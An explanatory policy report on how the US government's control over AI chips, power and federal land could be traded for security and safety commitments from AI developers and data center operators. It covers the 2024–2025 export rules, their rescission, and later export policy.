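# Access to chips, power and federal land as a reward for AI developers' security and safety practices

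## Why chips, power and land give governments leverage over AI developers

Conditional access is a government benefit, such as a license, lease or permit, that goes only to those who accept stated obligations. For example, a city may let a builder add floors to a tower if some of the apartments have low rents. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They need very large numbers of specialized chips, as much electricity as a city uses, and sites where they can bring the two together. Governments have some control over all three, so they can offer a developer chips for a country that could not otherwise import them, or a site or grid connection sooner than the market would provide one. In return, they can ask the developer to take steps such as guarding its models against theft or testing them for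 dangerous abilities before release.

A developer can decline such an offer, which limits what a government can ask in return. The developer's outside option is the best it can do without the government's offer. If a federal site would let a company open a data center two years earlier than it could on private land, the company will accept obligations only if they cost it less than those two years are worth. If V is the value of the offer before subtracting the cost of the obligations, and O is the value of the outside option, the developer will accept obligations costing up to V − O. That difference can be small even when the input is valuable, because a developer with a good private supplier has a high O. A shortage widens the difference only if the government can relieve it. Licenses and leases don't produce more memory chips, so a memory shortage hurts developers without giving the government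 much to trade.

### What a frontier data center consists of

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, defines one as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The hardware is either graphics processors (GPUs), of which Nvidia is the largest seller, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Nvidia in turn depends on other companies. Its suppliers include the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware.

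Data centers usually get electricity from the regional grid through a local utility, though some companies now install their own gas turbines. The land is mostly private. The largest sites go from empty ground to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

AI developers often do not run the data centers where they train models. They may be only tenants, while another company operates the building and its chips. Epoch AI therefore lists owners and users separately in its data on the largest sites. For Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, it lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner and Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI will occupy PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio, under 20-year leases, and that Nvidia, a chip supplier, has backed the project's debt with $105 billion in credit support. The campus in Abilene, Texas, is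 a joint venture within Stargate, a larger building program that OpenAI leads with the Japanese investor SoftBank. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts the campus's expected cost at well over $40 billion.

This division matters because a license or a lease binds whoever signs it. The operator commonly applies for the chips, land or grid connection. Its obligations bind the developer only if the two are the same company, the government makes the developer sign as well, or the operator writes the obligations into its rental contract. A government could therefore impose strict terms on every data center in a program and still have no agreement with the company whose models run there.

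### Which legal power the government holds over each input

The US government's main tool for controlling chips is the export license, which permits a particular export of a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses and can attach terms to them. Export rules don't limit how many chips a developer may buy for use inside the United States, so a developer that builds only there has no chip license that BIS could take away.

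But if the same developer, or a foreign operator that hopes to rent to it, wants a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, the project cannot get advanced American chips without the license. The rules also have a gap abroad, since they govern the movement of hardware more tightly than its use. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an article in the Italian outlet LaC News24, notes that they forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms but don't prevent those firms from using computing power remotely, by renting capacity over a network without possessing the chips.

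Because the government owns federal land, it can choose its tenants and set conditions in their leases without new regulation. *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), a memo from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, names the Departments of Energy, Interior and Commerce among the agencies that already have the legal authority and experience to put data centers on federal sites. It proposes competitive leasing and performance-based incentives to influence what companies build there, and argues that these sites need stricter security than ordinary data centers because they would host sensitive work. The memo's main aim, though, is to get data centers built quickly, and it warns that large-scale computing capacity might move offshore without federal help. If the government leases land because it fears losing the industry, it is poorly placed to threaten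 tenants with eviction.

Authority over electricity is divided among many more bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rates and terms for moving power over the transmission network. States and local regulators decide where facilities may be built, on what terms customers buy power at retail, and how those customers share the costs, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Regional grid operators plan and run the network. Utilities carry out interconnection, which is the approval and physical work needed to connect a large user or a power plant to the grid.

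In October 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of a plan from PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. PJM had proposed that very large new users either arrange matching generation or lose power first in an emergency. State officials decide whom to cut off first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. A federal rule that made grid service depend on how a customer tests its AI models would surely meet the same jurisdictional objection, and probably others.

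Counties also have a say in whether data centers get built. In Virginia, the largest data center market, a state commission regulates electricity tariffs while county boards control zoning. Loudoun County once approved most data centers automatically but is moving them to individual review, according to *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. The county's concerns are siting, building design, screening and noise. A county board can stop a frontier data center but has no evident reason to ask what its tenant does about dangerous capabilities, and the bodies that care about AI safety mostly can't block one.

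### How scarce the inputs are

The largest AI data centers now need about as much power as a big city. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and Abilene at about 824 MW. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs, and exclude cooling and electrical losses. Epoch assumes by default that total power is 1.2 times IT power for companies such as Amazon, which would bring New Carlisle to around 1,240 MW at peak. Epoch expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so they establish the general size of the top three sites but leave their order uncertain.

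Companies have much larger sites under construction. Epoch AI projects 2,263 MW for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin by the second quarter of 2028, and 1,925 MW for New Carlisle and 1,750 MW for a Stargate site in New Mexico by 2028. Epoch also calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, which it may well not, the record would double eight times while a developer waited five years for a grid connection.

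Money is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan $720–740 billion for the whole year, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. The plans break down as follows:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
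| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

These totals include ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, so they overstate spending on frontier AI. The strain on the companies' finances has begun to show. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, an article on the Ukrainian site Finance.ua that relays the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion in October because, it said, outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. It had the money but could not get the buildings or machines in time. A government can offer companies in that position earlier access to capacity, which is more valuable to them than a subsidy.

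Chips remain in short supply. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware. The company's commitments to its own suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion within six months. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory, which suggests that memory is among the scarcest components. Nvidia has an interest in describing its chips as scarce, so its purchase commitments, which oblige it to spend money, are stronger evidence of demand than its statements.

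Waits for electricity are harder to state in one number because published figures measure different things. The Belfer Center compares the time to build a data center with the time to build transmission lines. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on power plants, which also need grid connections. The evidence is weaker for data centers as customers. It consists of an average from the property firm JLL, in *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia*, and a figure in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor that appears to cover only the territory of Dominion Energy, Virginia's main utility.

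| What the figure measures | Time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction of a very large data center | 18–24 months | Belfer Center |
| Grid connection for data centers, average | 4 years or longer | JLL |
| 100 MW connection, apparently Dominion's territory, average | 7 years | Electrical Contractor |
| New power plant, from grid request to operation, median for plants that opened in 2025 | 5 years | Osmonbekov |
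| High-voltage transmission upgrade | often 7–10 years | Belfer Center |

A developer can thus finish a building years before the grid is ready to supply it. Some customers get power earlier by accepting a provisional connection, which the utility may interrupt when the grid is under strain. Others supply their own power.

Utilities' queues exaggerate the demand behind these waits, although the shortage is real. Developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts of connections for American data centers, about 83% of the country's utility-scale generating capacity, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to only about 28% of the requested amount, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Many companies file the same project with several utilities, and speculators file requests without having a customer.

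### Which shortage binds most, and for whom

Most observers now name electricity as the main constraint on companies building data centers in the United States. The think tank American Security Project calls limited power supply the most significant constraint on data center construction in *Securing the Stack* (2026), and estimates that 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was stalled as of May 2026. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov, more cautiously, that access to power was "probably the number one, if not top five" bottleneck. She expects 50 to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years companies hope for. The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive also rank electricity above land and water as a constraint, according to Mondaq's summary of their work, *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026).

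Some of these sources have a stake in the answer, since American Security Project wants faster permits for power projects and Marsh insures them. Construction timelines still support their conclusion. According to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, new factories and supply chains should ease the shortage of chips and memory by late 2027 or early 2028, while demand for power could halt new construction by 2030. The article draws on a report by the insurance broker Howden and a forecast from the research firm Gartner. The 2030 date is very uncertain, but the difference in lead times is much better established, because transmission lines take longer to build than almost anything else data centers depend on.

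Gillett argues more narrowly that the United States already generates enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. If he is right, governments have somewhat more leverage than they would in a general power shortage, because a company can buy turbines and generate its own electricity but needs a series of public approvals to build a high-voltage line across several counties. Approvals are only part of the delay, however. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that local opposition and shortages of skilled labor and equipment threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies. A federal agency can shorten its own review but can't do much about a shortage of skilled workers.

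Other buyers face different constraints. A Gulf operator with spare land and energy is limited mainly by chips, which it can't import without an export license that only the US government can grant. Export controls restrict Chinese companies most severely, and Nvidia's forecasts leave out all data center computing revenue from China. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, so an American power shortage affects them through the operators they rent from. They need finished data centers with chips already running, and they can shop among operators for them.

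A lack of land alone seems to hold back almost no AI developers. Companies compete for land with power, so some speculators claim places in the grid queue before they control a site, betting that they can sell a plot with a connection. Federal land is valuable to a developer insofar as it comes with a usable grid connection or faster permits. A lease on a remote site with neither would give the government very little leverage, whatever its terms.

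The US government has the most leverage over developers and operators that want to build abroad, because a single federal agency controls their access to American chips, which have no close substitute. Within the United States, the scarcest input is power, where federal authority is most divided. The federal government has full control over its own land, but land is also the input with the most private alternatives.

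### Security conditions and safety conditions

A government can set two kinds of conditions in return. Security conditions require protecting chips, sites, staff or model weights from theft, sabotage or unauthorized use, for example by guarding the server halls and counting the chips. (Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) Safety conditions govern how a developer tests, trains or deploys its models. For example, a developer might have to find out before release whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and hold it back if it can.

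A data center can meet every security condition while the model inside it remains dangerous. Locks and background checks keep thieves from taking the model, but they don't affect what it does for paying customers or whether it behaves as its developer intended. Security therefore can't replace any safety measure, but many safety measures depend on it, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's limits on what it will do for users.

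Security and safety obligations also fall on different companies. An operator can fence a site, vet its staff and keep track of its chips, no matter who rents them. Only the developer can decide how to train a model or when to release it. At Colossus 1, an obligation on SpaceXAI as owner could cover the premises and the hardware, but it would not by itself cover Anthropic's tests of its own models. Protecting model weights involves both companies, because the operator controls the machines that hold the weights and the developer controls who may log in and copy them. Operators often apply for the licenses and leases, so conditional access leans toward security even before anyone has decided what the policy is for.

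Governments also have their own reasons to want security. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which a report from American Security Project describes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers able to run AI. In the same report, American Security Project found that no federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people who work in AI data centers in the United States. The FedRAMP program requires federal systems in commercial clouds to meet physical security standards, but it does not cover most private infrastructure. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data center standards for military and intelligence use, but the government had not produced them as of June 2026. A security condition in a lease or license could therefore require measures that no general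 federal rule yet requires. The condition could also add less than it appears to if a company already vets its staff to protect its own investment.

The condition may instead serve industrial policy and have little to do with security or safety. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen domestic industries or their exports. A government that controls chips, sites or permits can use them to attract investment, win foreign customers for American hardware, or get data centers built faster. It may have good reasons for this, but the resulting agreement can mention security many times without changing how a developer handles its models.

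In each case, the question is whether a condition changed a developer's conduct or secured something else. The wording of an agreement is not enough to tell, because a company that promises what it already does has nothing to change, and one whose promise nobody checks may not change anything either. Better evidence would be that a developer adopted a practice after the offer that it had resisted before, or that a government withheld chips or land because a company had failed to comply. Where there is no such evidence, it helps to look at how many chips and how much investment the deal involved, and which company received the site.

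## Security conditions for foreign data centers in US chip export rules, 2024–2025

Under BIS controls in place by 2023, American sellers needed licenses to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). An export license usually covers one sale, so a growing data center that bought chips repeatedly would need many. In October 2024, BIS opened its validated end user (VEU) program to data centers in some of those countries. The government would vet an operator once, and approved items could then be shipped to it without individual licenses. In return, the operator would accept security conditions, open its records and let American officials inspect the site.

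The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this arrangement but gave operators a much stronger reason to join the program. In October 2024, an operator that stayed out lost only convenience, whereas under the January rule it would have had to compete for chips within a limited national quota.

### The October 2024 rule

The Validated End User program had previously covered only China and India, where most of its members were chip companies. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), published in the Federal Register, opened it to data centers in any country where the chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, which include China. An operator could apply itself, or a company that wanted to sell to it could apply on its behalf. Approval covered nearly everything on the US control list that a data center needs, except military equipment and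 a few other categories.

The application had to describe the operator's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, its dealings with governments and militaries, and any ties to organizations on US restricted-party lists. It also had to list current and potential customers, unless the law forbade that. For each site, the operator had to explain who could enter the building, who could log in, which companies supplied its network and how it would keep Chinese equipment out. A security plan had to cover logging, staff vetting and incident reports, and state how much computing power each intended use required. Someone with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement accepting on-site reviews.

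BIS would also consider whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. That government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments to give them, so an operator with excellent security could fail to qualify because the host government would not negotiate.

The End-User Review Committee decided whether to approve an operator. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense and Energy are the other permanent members. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to approve an operator, so any one department could block it, but needs only a majority to remove one.

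A successful applicant would receive a letter listing the approved items and the conditions of the authorization. BIS would adapt the conditions to the risks of each case. Its examples included barring people who worked for blacklisted organizations and limiting the computing power that customers from countries of concern could use. That limit would have narrowed the remote-access gap in the export rules. The operator would report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and how they used the computing power. The government could inspect the site and revise, suspend or revoke the authorization.

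The reward was speed and predictability, since an approved operator could order chips without waiting for a decision on each purchase. A rejected operator faced no new license requirement and could still apply for ordinary licenses, which limited how much BIS could demand. BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications. The security conditions attached to an item would end if the government later stopped requiring a license for it.

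### How the January 2025 rule raised the price of refusing

The AI Diffusion Rule required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased or tightened that requirement by country. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the text, lists 19 favored destinations, including the United States itself, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Companies based and operating there could receive chips without a license after signing a certificate. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) counts 25 embargoed destinations, for which BIS would normally refuse a license. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and the Gulf states, fell into a middle tier.

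For 2025 through 2027, each middle-tier country received an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. BIS would presume approval of applications until the country reached that total and deny them afterward. A country could double its allocation if its government gave the United States security assurances, but none had qualified when BIS published the rule.

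Small purchases were exempt, with each buyer allowed up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a license. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated this with roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. By the same conversion, a country's allocation came to about 50,000 chips over three years. Because the cap counted computing power, the allocation would cover fewer chips if they were newer and faster.

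Chips for validated end users did not count toward the country's allocation, as BIS explained in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule now divided data center operators into two kinds:

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible companies | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a favored destination | Those from anywhere except embargoed countries and Macau |
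| Where they could build | Anywhere except embargoed countries and Macau, under one authorization | One country per authorization |
| Limit on chips | Shares of the company's own computing power | A fixed cap in each country |
| Customer list | Not required | Required |

For a national VEU, the cap rose each quarter until 2027. These are the main steps, with the number of chips worked out from the White House's conversion:

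| Date | Cap per company in each country | Approximate number of chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single national VEU could have held more than six times as many chips as its entire country could obtain through ordinary licenses. A large operator in the middle tier had no comparable way to get American chips. By making the operator's alternatives worse, BIS had given it much more reason to accept the government's terms than it had in October.

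Universal VEUs faced no fixed cap, but they had to keep most of their computing power in favored countries, with no more than 25% in the middle tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A universal VEU based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there, so it could not keep expanding abroad without also expanding at home. For example, an American cloud company with a million equivalent chips could put at most 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle tier and up to 70,000 in any single country there.

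The percentages applied to chips that the company and its affiliates owned, so if a developer rented chips, their owner would have had to meet the limits for them. The limits therefore fell mainly on the large cloud companies, even when the chips ran someone else's models.

### Security standards and their deadlines

A company seeking universal or national VEU status had to follow a list of 19 guidelines. BIS could ask more of national VEUs, depending on the risks of the country, but it could not impose further requirements as a condition of approving a universal VEU's original application. BIS therefore could not have added a safety condition when a large American cloud company applied for universal status.

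The compliance date was May 15, 2025 for most of the rule and January 15, 2026 for three of the most demanding guidelines, which covered the security of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity, and staff.

A site had to meet the federal FedRAMP High standard for chips and data, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this each year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a response within 15 minutes. Operators also had to be able to detect hardware tampering and have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips.

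The AI-specific guideline required operators to store the weights of controlled models on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. Operators also had to determine the output rate each connection to the weights needed and block anything faster. If a thief could extract the weights within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model with one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. Many commercial services would probably have exceeded it and needed the narrow interface.

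The staff guideline covered everyone with access to the site or its systems. Operators had to exclude candidates who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, and look more closely at candidates who had worked for companies from such a country. They also had to run a program to detect insider threats.

An applicant could gain VEU status by certifying that it would meet these three guidelines by the deadline. A national VEU approved early in 2025 could therefore have installed as many as 100,000 chips before it had to meet them. The delay was reasonable because certification takes time and few foreign sites would have been ready. But it also meant that the government would grant much of the reward before it could check whether the applicant had met the most expensive requirements.

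Other guidelines required operators to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from embargoed countries, in practice mostly China. Operators had to follow US restrictions on investment in Chinese technology even if they were not American. They also had to account for their chips at each site twice a year and report any theft or loss during shipment within 30 days.

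### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule also placed export controls on model weights for the first time. Exporters needed a license to send the weights of certain advanced closed models to any foreign country, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the favored destinations. The controls applied even if a company produced the weights abroad with American chips.

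The control covered only closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published their weights, that took a large amount of computation to train. The threshold could rise as open models improved, releasing more closed models from the control, because BIS would not control a model that took less computation than someone would need to match the best published model. BIS evidently saw little point in controlling weights when anyone could download an equally capable model.

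Companies from favored countries could keep controlled weights at a middle-tier site, provided the site met the three guidelines with the January 2026 deadline. The rule thus rewarded developers for securing weights with access to foreign sites, which bears on them more directly than a rule about chips does. It also let developers publish a controlled model online with no test of what it might help people do, even though they could not send the same model to an insecure data center in Warsaw.

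### From application to first shipment

A hypothetical Polish company that wanted 60,000 chips of this class for a data center near Warsaw by September 2025 would have needed about 950 million TPP, more than Poland's entire allocation. If BIS had enforced the rule, ordinary licenses would not have been enough, even with no other Polish buyer using any of the allocation. The order would have fit under the national VEU cap for that quarter, which was 1.27 billion TPP.

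The company would apply because it owned the chips. If another firm ran them, that firm would need its own national VEU status, and the two should apply together. If the company ran its own chips but rented the building from a landlord who supplied the guards, BIS would want written assurances from the landlord. The company could not qualify unless the Polish government reached an arrangement with the United States.

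The application would name the company's owners and customers and set out its security plans. It would also explain how the company could verify that the chips had stayed in Poland. One method is to measure how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay would suggest that someone had moved the chips. If every member of the review committee voted yes, BIS would issue a letter, which the company could show to suppliers before its name appeared on the official list.

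The exporter would then get the company's signed promise to follow the program's terms, and the two would agree on when to give notice of shipments. The export filing would carry the code C77, which *New BIS License Types* (2025), a notice to exporters, introduced for national VEUs. The company and its supplier would plan a secure route with a documented chain of custody, and staff in Warsaw would inspect and count the chips on arrival. The company could have the chips running in September, four months before it had to meet the strictest security standards.

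Suppose a French developer wanted to rent some of the chips. It could run existing models on them without special permission, and it could fine-tune a controlled model if that took no more than 25% of the computation used in the model's original training. The operator would need permission from BIS before the developer could train a new controlled model there, because Poland was not a favored destination. None of these steps would have required anyone to check whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

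### How much of this concerned the development of models

The conditions in the two rules served four purposes:

| Purpose | Main conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Preventing diversion of chips | Customer and ownership disclosure, inventories, inspections, limits on transfers, secure shipment and disposal |
| Protecting model weights | Dedicated storage, limits on output, staff vetting, licenses for weights |
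| Keeping computing power in the United States or favored countries | Country and company caps, geographic percentages, limits on where frontier training could take place |
| Governing how models are developed | No requirements for testing, safeguards or release decisions |

Some conditions served more than one purpose. Guards protect both chips and model weights, and removing Chinese equipment may prevent spying and help American suppliers. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States was the clearest case of industrial policy, though it also kept more chips under US jurisdiction.

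Two of the 19 guidelines came close to regulating how models are developed. One restricted advanced training, but only by location and customer nationality. The other prohibited certain uses, such as unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses. This meaningfully limits what customers may do, but a developer could still train and release a dangerous model for lawful purposes.

In the October rule, BIS warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its remedy was to keep the chips away from adversaries, which would not prevent a trusted company's own model from helping customers develop such weapons.

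The January rule reduced what BIS would learn about the use of computing power. The October rule had required every approved data center to report how its customers were using its chips. The January rule dropped that requirement, though a safety regulator would have valued the usage reports more than most of the requirements that remained. The new rule required customer lists only from national VEUs, and CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows that the regulations still limited the application's customer list to them in June 2026.

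### Whether BIS approved any data center

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center under either version of the program. The list of approved users published with the October rule contained only members of the older program in China and India, as expected on the rule's first day. BIS accepted applications immediately but announced that it was still preparing further rules for the program, which gave operators a reason to wait. The AI Diffusion Rule changed the terms about 15 weeks later. To be approved before then, an applicant would have needed both its government's assurances and a committee's unanimous approval.

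The government has shown it is willing to withdraw VEU status. In August 2025, BIS adopted an order ending the program for foreign-owned chip plants in China from December 31, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security closure of Validated End User programme* (2025). Because that order covered a whole class of recipients, it is weak evidence that BIS would have expelled a single data center for failing a security audit. There is also no sign that the data center conditions changed any operator's conduct.

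### The dispute over the rule

American companies disagreed about the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq, several prominent technology and AI firms argued that it would hold back American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) likewise reports that critics expected the rule to weaken the country's competitive position, while supporters welcomed its limits on the spread of advanced AI to adversaries.

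The White House responded to the complaint about lost sales by arguing that the overwhelming majority of chip orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, were small enough to need no license, and that the new exemption would speed them up. But chipmakers' revenue depends on the number of chips they sell, not the number of orders, and one order for 100,000 chips includes more chips than fifty orders for 1,700 each. The rule could therefore have helped most customers while still restricting a large part of the market.

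The rule's defenders had a stronger argument about diversion. The Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* noted that existing controls on China and Russia had loopholes, and the rule set limits on a much broader group of countries. A national cap limits how many chips can be diverted through a country, even if its government is careless. But it also restricts honest buyers, and smugglers could still accumulate chips by placing small exempt orders through enough companies.

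The effect on American competitiveness depended on whether middle-tier buyers could find good alternatives. As long as they could not, a cap would give the United States leverage while losing it few sales. If Chinese chips became good enough, the cap would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would lose both the sales and its leverage to impose security conditions. BIS published allocations only through 2027, citing the changing industry, so it did not have to predict far ahead how good the alternatives would be.

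Middle-tier governments objected instead to being left out of the favored destinations, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and excluded Poland and Portugal, both NATO allies. When BIS turned against the rule in May 2025, it said the rule had created tensions with partners reduced to "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

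Under the rule, these countries could still obtain more chips. Their governments could double the national allocation by offering assurances, and their companies could seek national VEU status. But a Polish-owned company could never become a universal VEU, while a French-owned one could. If the purpose was to reward secure operators, this was a serious flaw, because nationality determined which status a company could seek before anyone examined its security.

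BIS later objected to the rule's regulatory burden as well. It had earlier argued that a three-year schedule would make the rules predictable for industry. The schedule did make the caps predictable, but operators would still have had to pay for the audits, staff vetting and new equipment. These arguments were never tested in practice, because BIS announced two days before the main compliance date that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

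## From limits on chip exports to promoting American AI abroad, 2025–2026

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This let foreign buyers have more American chips, but it also removed most of foreign operators' reason to accept the rule's security conditions. BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it "in the future," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The same day, BIS discouraged the use of Chinese chips by warning that companies using Huawei's Ascend chips risked violating US export controls.

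Without the Diffusion Rule, an operator in Malaysia or Brazil could generally buy advanced chips without a license unless it had a Chinese parent company. This access was almost as good as anything BIS could offer, so BIS had little to trade for inspections or staff vetting. BIS kept more leverage in the roughly 40 countries that the 2023 controls covered, including the Gulf states.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, leaving companies to judge how much of it still mattered. In November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General to decide whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The act requires agencies to submit rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them.

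BIS also had to explain which controls it was still enforcing. On May 31, 2026, it confirmed that a 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even at their sites outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using chips they had received contrary to the guidance. It did not define the term, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

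### The American AI exports program

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exporting the full American AI "stack," from chips to models and applications, to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. It argued that these countries would otherwise turn to rivals. The same chapter called for stronger enforcement against chip diversion and suggested using features in the chips to verify their location.

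President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, on the day the plan appeared. It told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from consortia led by industry. Each proposal had to name its target countries, say who would build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wanted. The package itself had to include:

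- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, with an account of how much of the hardware came from American factories
- systems for preparing and labeling data
- AI models
- measures to secure the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. The winning proposals become "priority AI export packages" with preferred access to existing federal support, such as loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The order created no new fund, so the value of winning depends on what the lending agencies agree to finance. Commerce began in October 2025 by asking companies how the program should work.

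The executive order required proposals to comply with export controls and include security measures, but it set no standard for those measures and did not require developers to have tested their models for dangerous abilities. Commerce could add such a requirement when it selects packages, but its leverage over the largest companies would be modest, because a company planning to spend $200 billion in a year has little need for a federal loan. The financing matters more to foreign buyers with less money and to smaller American suppliers that want to sell to them.

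### Selling H200 chips to China for a share of the money

China was the exception to the policy of selling widely until the government began allowing sales there in return for a share of the proceeds. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips in China in return for export licenses. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

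The Bureau of Industry and Security put the licensing side of this policy into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It would now review applications for chips in the H200's performance range case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions mostly protected American buyers. Sales to China could not delay orders from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the shipments of the same chip for use in the United States.

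The Chinese recipient also had to screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test each shipment before export.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids charging a fee for a license application. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States meant importing them first, and imports can be taxed. In January 2026 the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, with exemptions for chips that would stay in American data centers. The tariff on a China-bound chip with a customs value of $30,000 would be $7,500.

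The H200 policy is the clearest case in this period of a license exchanged for money. A payment is easy to verify, unlike a security practice, and the government receives it with each shipment. But the 25% payment does nothing to reduce the risk that justified the control, such as a Chinese military laboratory obtaining the chip. It could even weaken enforcement, since the government loses revenue whenever it refuses a license. The sums may have been small in practice, because Nvidia was still leaving Chinese data center revenue out of its forecasts in late 2026.

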